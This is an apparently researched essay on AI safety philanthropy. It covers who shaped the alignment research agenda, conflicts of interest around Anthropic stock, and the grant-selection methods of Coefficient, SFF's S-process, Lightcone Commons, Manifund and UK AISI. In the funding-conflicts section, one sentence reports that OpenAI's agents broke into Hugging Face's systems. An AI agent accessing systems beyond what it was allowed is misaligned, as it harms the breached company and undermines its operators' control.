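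Other people in the discussion doubted that more ambition would help. One thought it reasonable for ambitious projects to face a higher bar, because they are harder to do well. Another said that ambition often makes research worse, since people ignore interesting results they can't yet see how to scale up. A third said that the typical safety researcher is new to research, so probably shouldn't start with the hardest problems. Braun largely accepted the point about newcomers, and added that grantmakers might not be able to fix the bias, which probably exists in every field.

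Interpretability was the most contentious example. Braun counted some of it as valuable ambitious work. But one respondent thought it had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because it drew in people who could have done other work, and that its grand aims had made the research worse. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a milder version of this criticism in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying the subject was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. He still thinks it is useful. He once saw a low chance that it would matter enormously, and now sees a high chance that it will matter moderately.

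Whether interpretability drew too many people depends on what they would otherwise have done. If half of them would have taken ordinary machine-learning jobs, alignment lost only the other half's time. Even if it did draw too many, philanthropists don't seem to have been the main cause. Researchers at AI companies started interpretability research, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued that it is urgent, and realistically possible, to understand models before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Private investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Commenters on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* discuss another attraction of the work, that knowing how models work may also help people build better ones.

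Open Philanthropy leaned slightly the other way. Its 2025 call for proposals listed seven research areas that involved looking inside models but marked only one, on practical uses, as a favorite. It also asked for alternatives to the technique that most interpretability researchers were using. Philanthropists also paid for fellowships that trained people in the subject, so donors share some of the responsibility, but they were following a trend that companies had started.

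### Companies, language models and governments

Companies may have influenced the research agenda at least as much as foundations did. They had the most capable models, and many experiments were possible only inside companies until outsiders could use good models. By one rough estimate from around 2023, four AI companies together spent about $32 million a year on safety research, less than the $46 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. But that estimate was calculated by roughly doubling staff salaries, so it probably leaves out much of the value of the companies' computers and unreleased models.

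Companies also had their own reasons to do some of this work. Commenters on *The AI people have been right a lot* doubted that the safety movement had made interpretability research start earlier or grow faster, since a company that sells AI wants to understand its product. The commercial motive is clearer for training models on human preferences, which began partly as safety research. Papers on this method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as it became a standard way to make chatbots useful and spread through an industry that foundations had hardly funded.

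Language models probably changed the field most. Before 2020 nobody knew what kind of system would be dangerous, so it made sense to study ideal agents in the abstract. Afterwards researchers could test real models that understood instructions and sometimes misbehaved. Donors, companies and universities all moved toward experiments at about the same time, which is what we would expect if they were responding to the same models. A foundation that wanted to keep the field on abstract theory would have had to fund researchers to work without the most interesting evidence available.

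Governments began funding this work later. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023", but its own figures do not support this well. The government items total about $339 million, including some announced budgets that cover four or five years, and Coefficient committed more than $339 million in 2025 alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) coordinates a £27 million fund for alignment research, whose partners include Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences as well as public agencies. The fund has made grants to 60 projects. It is worth about $34 million in total, roughly a fifth of Resolution's grant.

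Government funding helps us judge the philanthropists' influence because governments are new funders with different preferences. They took up testing models for dangerous abilities, a practice that nonprofits with philanthropic money had helped to develop. The EU's AI Office and new institutes in Canada and Australia account for about two-thirds of the $96.7 million for testing. But governments also had good reasons of their own to fund this work, because ministers wanted to know what the new models could do. The British institute shifted the emphasis towards security. It replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, and by 2026 it was testing whether models could carry out long attacks on computer networks.

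Donors probably sped up work on testing and control, and did much less for interpretability or for training on human preferences. They had some influence on methods, mostly by supporting a shift toward experiments that had already begun. Their influence on networks of researchers looks larger, although the evidence is mostly a list of people who received money and stayed in the field. If fellowship records showed that trainees moved into new topics soon after large grants and before companies or governments showed interest, donors would also deserve more credit for which problems the field studied.

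### Living on AI companies' wealth

Future money will come largely from AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public (reported in Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Most of that would go to other causes, but 1 percent would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient staff write in a hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years.

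Anthropic has since gone public, and its founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Manifund expects the foundation to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's program.

Money from this source rises and falls with the value of a few companies. One advantage is that rapid AI progress would make donors richer just when the work is most urgent, while if AI turns out to be less powerful than people expect, the companies will lose value and the field will also need less money. But share prices can also collapse because of fraud, competition or a recession. The money would then disappear while the danger remained, much as happened with FTX.

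Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, also alleges a conflict of interest. Bass says that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, holds Anthropic stock whose value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. According to Bass, the organizations that depend on this money include METR, which assesses Anthropic's models, and groups that warn the public about AI. Bass argues that these organizations therefore cannot risk Anthropic failing, and that their warnings help create demand for regulation that Anthropic wants.

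Part of this is overstated. Moskovitz and Tuna were funding alignment research in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, so the field would not simply end if the company failed. Bass also says that METR is on Anthropic's "payroll", but having a donor who owns shares in a company is different from being paid by that company. It is still reasonable to worry that if a foundation's wealth depends heavily on one AI company, its grantees may hesitate to publish something that could damage that company, even if nobody asks them to hold back.

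The conflict of interest could also hurt Anthropic's rivals. Coefficient funds Redwood, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. There is no sign that the funding affected the investigation, but OpenAI could fairly ask whether a donor with a stake in its main competitor should be funding the investigators.

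Coefficient responded to this kind of concern in October 2026. According to Manifund, it said that by default it and Good Ventures would give the Against Malaria Foundation all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, so that no financial interest could influence Coefficient's grants on AI policy. This is a good policy for those investments, because a malaria charity has no say over who tests AI models. But Manifund does not say whether the policy covers the older Anthropic stock that Bass describes, which is the main subject of the accusation.

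Selling or giving away that stock would remove the financial motive, but not the friendships and shared careers that connect funders, evaluators and companies. Hubinger, for example, worked at Anthropic while helping to choose Timaeus and Apollo for early grants. A few funders have tried to keep more distance from the companies. The Astralis Foundation, which planned to direct about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. If evaluators with such funding tested the same models as Coefficient's grantees and reached harsher conclusions about Anthropic, Bass's suspicion would deserve much more weight.

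## How alignment grants are chosen, and what the evidence on review implies

Few alignment grants go through anything like an NIH study section. At the largest funders, staff look for projects and recommend them to their superiors. Other donors let outsiders decide, and a British government program uses expert review. Hardly anyone has tested these procedures on alignment research, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields.

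### Officers, calls and founders

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, according to Manifund, and 43 of its staff work on AI grants. Hazell (2026) describes the job in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, written after two and a half years there. When a proposal arrives, a grantmaker investigates it and, if it looks good, writes a recommendation for senior staff. The grantmaker can also reshape the project, for example by making half the money depend on milestones. Sometimes a grantmaker starts without a proposal, decides that the field lacks an organization working on some problem, writes a plan for one, and pitches it to people who might run it.

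Warren Weaver and ARPA-E's program directors also picked projects this way. Coefficient's choices are harder to check than ARPA-E's because there is usually no reviewer ranking to compare them with.

Open calls let more people apply but narrow the subject in advance. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical research included about a hundred example projects. Through *Project Tailwind*, which began in September 2026, Coefficient asks founders to take on problems "that no one owns" and lists initiatives it wants to exist. New organizations can get $200,000 to $2 million to start, and funding to expand runs from $20 million to more than $200 million. Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that are off the subject or look AI-generated.

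Tailwind is probably a cheaper way to get work on a neglected problem than paying established researchers to switch, given how much money NIH needed to get scientists to change topics even slightly. But it relies heavily on a few people at Coefficient having noticed the right gaps.

Hazell estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If 45 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $22 million on average. Hazell regularly saw proposals that probably deserved money wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time for them. Coefficient paused its open call on AI governance, partly so that staff could spend more time creating projects.

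Hazell calls the headcount a 20-minute estimate, and wrote the post to persuade people to become grantmakers. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back technical funding, but said that when the foundation looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Hazell and Favaloro could both be right if the scarce skill is getting good projects started, more than judging them.

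### The S-process with two recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies on part-time "recommenders", twelve in each of the last two years, and an algorithm that combines their judgments. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the S in "S-Process" stands for "simulation", because the software lets a donor see the results of delegating the money in many different ways.

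Recommenders draw a curve for each application showing how valuable each further dollar would be to that applicant, instead of giving a score or proposing a grant size. The curve normally falls, since a group's first $100,000 might pay for its best researcher and its tenth $100,000 for a nicer office. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much money each should direct. In a simulation, the recommenders then take turns giving money wherever they value the next dollar most.

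Suppose a donor lets two recommenders, Ana and Ben, direct $200,000 each, and they allocate it $100,000 at a time. This is how much they value a dollar to each of three applicants:

| | Theory group | Testing group | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, first $100,000 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Ana, second $100,000 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben, first $100,000 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Ben, second $100,000 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

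Ana gives her first $100,000 to the theory group, which she values at 10. Ben gives his first $100,000 to the testing group. Ana would have funded testing next, but Ben has already paid for its first $100,000, so more money there is worth only 5 to her. She gives her second $100,000 to the theory group instead, which she values at 6. Ben gives his second $100,000 to the training course, which he values at 8, because he values more testing at only 6. The theory group ends up with $200,000, and the testing group and training course get $100,000 each.

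Averaging the two sets of values gives a different split. The testing group averages 8 for its first $100,000 and 5.5 for its second. The course averages 6 for its first $100,000 and the theory group 5.5, and both average 3 for their second. So the testing group would get $200,000 of the same $400,000, and the other two would get $100,000 each. The theory group loses half its money because Ben thinks funding it has almost no value.

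Separate budgets therefore let one enthusiastic recommender fund a project that doesn't interest the others. SFF also includes a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of everyone's, but in 2025 it directed only $3.6 million of the $34.3 million.

The 2025 results suggest that champions matter. The recommenders worked in three tracks: Main, Freedom and Fairness. Leaving aside the simulated average, 33 of the 88 grants got all their money from a single track, and only nine got money from all three. PIBBSS, the fellowship for more speculative research, received $1,014,000, including $1,002,000 from the three Freedom recommenders. But a recommender may hold back because somebody else is already paying, as Ana did with the testing group, so a zero from the other tracks is not necessarily a vote against a grant.

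A full round takes months, so SFF also makes Speculation Grants. About 40 people have budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each and can approve a grant without waiting for the round. SFF later subtracts that advance from whatever the round recommends. If the theory group had already received $50,000, it would get another $150,000. An applicant whose advance exceeds its recommendation keeps the difference, and these differences totaled $590,000 in 2025.

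### Two hundred applications and 30 hours

In 2026, SFF had about 200 proposals to evaluate, up from about 120 the year before, and told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. One recommender complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the instructions allowed an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and rate each one, which is about 20 seconds per application. The recommender thinks they did not read any application in full.

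Some recommenders also struggled to turn their opinions into curves. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The recommender revised some of them after a colleague objected, though a commenter who may have been that recommender said the original figures made more sense in context. A weakness of the method is that someone who draws a slightly wrong curve may not notice how it changes the final grant, whereas a program officer who recommends $2 million knows what that means.

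The organizers replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals, and that Speculation Grants worth more than $8 million had gone out in April and May. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), who had taken part in four rounds, was still positive about the process overall. But he had sometimes spent several times the official 30 hours, and he thought the system was "clearly breaking down" under so many applications.

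Applications closed on April 22, and SFF announced the results on September 30. As of mid-October, it was recommending $63.13 million across 115 grants, compared with the $14 million to $28 million it had expected. If each of the twelve recommenders kept to their 30 hours, they directed about $175,000 per hour of their time.

| Who directed the money | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 recommenders) | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
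| Freedom Track (3) | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track (3) | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Simulated average | – | $10.40 million |

Three people therefore directed half the money. The S-process allows this by design, because donors decide at the end whose arguments convinced them. So the choice of recommenders, and the donors' opinion of them, can matter more than anything in an application.

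### Blocked and withdrawn recommendations

A company called Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the rounds and can refuse to handle a grant it thinks would do more harm than good. In 2026 it sent 30 to 35 doubtful proposals to nine outside organizations and asked for a positive or negative opinion. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says these opinions were never binding. But early messages to recommenders had described the panel as able to veto grants, and SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake. He also acknowledged delays and a "backlash from some Evaluators", and admitted that SFC had not gone ahead with some grants they recommended.

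SFC told applicants that it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work that would predictably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. A funder is entitled to make that choice, but the way SFC took advice is harder to defend. It invited opinions from organizations it had previously recommended for funding or worked with, and favored ones active in the same area as the proposed grant. Some of them could easily be competing with the applicants for money. Five of the nine organizations are anonymous, and recommenders see how many opinions were positive or negative but not who gave them, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether a rival objected.

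The donors also changed their minds about one grant after announcing it. On October 3, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who had already received a Speculation Grant. Its stated reason was public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", not the quality of his research. Donors and organizers still decide whom they are willing to be associated with, even though the algorithm can divide money among recommenders.

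### Lightcone Commons and regranting

Oliver Habryka, whose team helped develop SFF's software, launched an alternative in July 2026. It keeps the basic idea but lets any number of donors join (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away overall. Suppose one donor would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, and the first is giving away three times as much overall. The first donor pays $75,000 of the initial $100,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total.

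Habryka also tried to fix some of SFF's problems. The application has four required sections, evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know, and no donor or evaluator can block another's grant. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct. Manifund reports that Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million in its first round. Its fifteen evaluators would then receive an average of $60,000 if nobody got a discount.

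That fee could pay for much more careful work than SFF gets in 30 hours. It also rewards evaluators for winning donors' confidence, which is only a rough measure of whether they are right. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* raises the concern that recommenders will tell donors what they want to hear. Habryka answers that evaluators with different worldviews criticize one another, while a foundation's staff share a reputation and have good reason to protect it. That answer is plausible if donors read the criticism. Habryka suggests that a donor with no trusted evaluator set aside about ten hours for reading and watching the debates.

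Unlike an officer, a temporary evaluator usually can't promise a group money for next year or track its progress, and is badly placed to recruit someone for a project that doesn't exist yet. A commenter on the same post who had tried such recruiting in reproductive genetics found that each grant took at least days, and more often weeks or months, with no assurance that a donor would pay for it. SFF does keep some continuity, since three to six recommenders usually return each year.

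Regranting on Manifund is simpler. A regrantor with a budget reads a public proposal and decides alone, sometimes within days. Including gifts from ordinary donors, the site moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, an average of about $42,000 each. Lightcone Commons has a version called direct grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 now and the next round supports that project, the $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. This gives grantors quick feedback, but only on whether they predicted the evaluators' opinions.

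### The British panel

The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the closest thing the field has to conventional peer review. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Every application was assessed for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability, and 101 were shortlisted. Staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, 60 of which won funding.

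The first stage eliminated about seven in eight applications, and 59 percent of shortlisted applicants were then funded, so most of the selection happened before the experts saw a full proposal. Reviewers elsewhere are fairly good at rejecting weak work, but a cut that severe must also have removed many decent projects, and there is little reason to trust quick judgments about which decent projects are better.

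### What carries over from other fields

Reviewers can't make fine distinctions among good proposals, and of the findings from NIH, this one applies most easily to alignment. If anything, alignment reviewers should find such distinctions harder to make, because their field has fewer settled standards than biomedicine. But alignment differs from biomedicine in several ways that affect who should choose grants.

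Qualified reviewers are scarce, and many know the applicants. If each of SFF's twelve recommenders gives an opinion on 50 of 200 proposals, each proposal gets three opinions on average. With reviewers like those at Austria's science fund, the average of three scores would have a reliability of about 0.5, well below the usual standard. This counts against a panel that ranks by average score, and in favor of officers and regrantors, who can use what they know about a person. Personal knowledge is especially useful when an applicant has no record, but relying on it also favors people who already know a grantmaker. Similarly, NIH reviewers were better informed about work in their own area but also biased toward it. A lottery among fundable applicants whom the grantmakers don't know would partly offset the advantage of personal connections.

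Citations are also a poorer guide to value in alignment than in medicine. A safety test that two AI companies quietly adopt could matter more than a paper with a thousand citations. Li and Agha's evidence that panels can recognize exceptional work rests mostly on citations and patents, so it supports panels less strongly in alignment. This doesn't strengthen the case for lotteries, because the studies that found scores uninformative also used citations. An officer who follows a group for several years can at least find out whether anyone uses its work.

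Many people in the field think AI systems may become very powerful within a few years, which makes delay more harmful. Suppose research is useful only if someone does it within the next three years. A group that waits five months for a decision has 31 of the 36 months left, so slow review has to pick projects about 16 percent better than an immediate decision would to make up for the delay. That is easier if a few projects hold most of the value, and harder if good proposals are all worth about the same. The calculation assumes the group does nothing while it waits. Still, a possible deadline clearly favors regranting and Speculation Grants over a panel that meets once a year.

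Harmful projects are a serious problem for regranting. If ten regrantors judge a harmful project independently, each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one, and any of them can fund it, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. This is the unilateralist's curse. Vetoes have the same problem in reverse. If ten people can each block a grant, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, they will block 65 percent of good projects. Requiring three objections would cut that to 7 percent, and would still stop almost any project that most of the ten correctly saw as dangerous.

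The possibility of harm is a good reason to have a shared check on grants and not leave decisions entirely to chance or one enthusiast. It doesn't mean the people who do the checking should also pick the winners. SFC would also have caused less trouble if it had raised its objections before recommenders spent weeks on the applications.

A few grants may produce most of the value. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a smaller donor, works on that assumption. *Our grantmaking process* compares the fund to an investor who backs many start-ups and expects to profit from a few. The usual example of a high-value grant is the MATS fellowship. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger's account of a $250,000 grant in 2019 to MATS, then a student side project. Its first group had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 at a time. Berger chose the example because it went well, and said many of Coefficient's most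 important grantees had not looked important at first.

If grants differ so much in value, even weak information about them is worth using, as the model in the discussion of lotteries showed. This is a reason not to award large grants by lottery, and to have several separate budgets so that an unusual project needs only one convinced backer. There is little evidence for relying on a single enthusiast, though, since neither ARPA-E's record nor the study of rejected conference papers shows that one keen reviewer is a sign of better work.

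On balance, officers and several independent evaluators look better suited than panels or lotteries to grants of a million dollars or more, as long as someone checks for harm first. The case for lotteries is much stronger for small grants to people without a track record.

### A draw for small grants

The main reason is grantmakers' time. If the average grantmaker directs $22 million in a 2,000-hour year, that is $11,000 an hour. At that rate, a $30,000 grant deserves less than three hours of attention. (The average is only a rough guide, because a grantmaker's least useful hour is presumably worth less.)

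A suitable program already exists. The first round of grantmaking.ai, housed at Manifund, had $1 million to give away in 2026. It received 581 applications and screened out 143. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects won an average of about $30,000. A partial lottery for a similar round might work like this:

1. Each person enters once, with a short application.
2. Staff look for possible harm before anyone judges quality, and pass doubtful cases to a larger group.
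3. Two reviewers who don't work with the applicant decide whether the project is fundable, and record a score.
4. Reviewers fund up to a third of the winners outright, so that a project with a strong champion doesn't depend on luck.
5. A computer draws the rest without using the scores, with separate draws for theory and experiments if the funder wants both.
6. Staff tell applicants who lost the draw that their projects were fundable, as the British Academy does.

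With 91 fundable projects and 33 grants, reviewers would choose 11 projects and the computer would draw 22 from the other 80. Each of those 80 would have a 27.5 percent chance of a grant. If a proper investigation takes three hours per project, the draw would save 240 hours.

The time saved is less than it seems, because two reviewers would still have to read each of the 438 applications that survived the initial screen. At 15 minutes per review, that takes 219 hours. A funder could reduce the reading by drawing lots before review, as the Hamburg foundation does, but doing so is riskier in a field where one unusual project might matter enormously.

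The draw also can't widen a narrow pool of applicants. If only people who already read the same forums hear about the program, all the winners will come from that group. A draw is unsuitable for an organization with twenty salaries to pay, since a bad result could close a good laboratory. Like any lottery, it also doesn't account for how projects depend on one another.

### Why one round can't settle it

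Suppose a funder wanted to prove that a new way of choosing grants was better. It could randomly assign fundable proposals to the old method or the new one. Three years later, judges who didn't know which method had picked a project would decide whether other researchers were using its results. If 20 percent of grants succeed under the old method and 30 percent under the new one, that is a large improvement. The number of grants needed in each arm of the trial is

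(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the funder hopes to find.

A trial with two arms would need 580 grants, and SFF made 115 in its 2026 main round. The trial would take five such rounds, then three more years for the last results to come in. With only 115 grants split between the two methods, it would miss the improvement about three times in four. It could reliably detect only a much larger improvement, from 20 percent to about 44 percent.

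BlueDot made well over a thousand small grants in 2026, so it could fill both arms within a year. But those grants can pay for as little as travel or a short project, so it might be hard to find any outcome three years later that depended on them. A success rate is also the wrong measure if a few grants produce most of the value, because two methods could have the same success rate even if only one of them selected the project worth more than all the rest.

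Funders can learn from their past decisions without running a trial. After its 2025 round, SFF published a list of further grants that it would have recommended with more money (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*). Those applicants could be compared with the ones who were funded, although the list may have helped some of them find other donors. SFF also has every recommender's curves, so in 2028 it could ask outside researchers which of the 2025 projects had proved useful, then check which recommenders had valued those projects most. Twelve recommenders are too few to show which kind of person judges best, but donors would have a record to use when they decide each year how much money to trust each returning recommender with.
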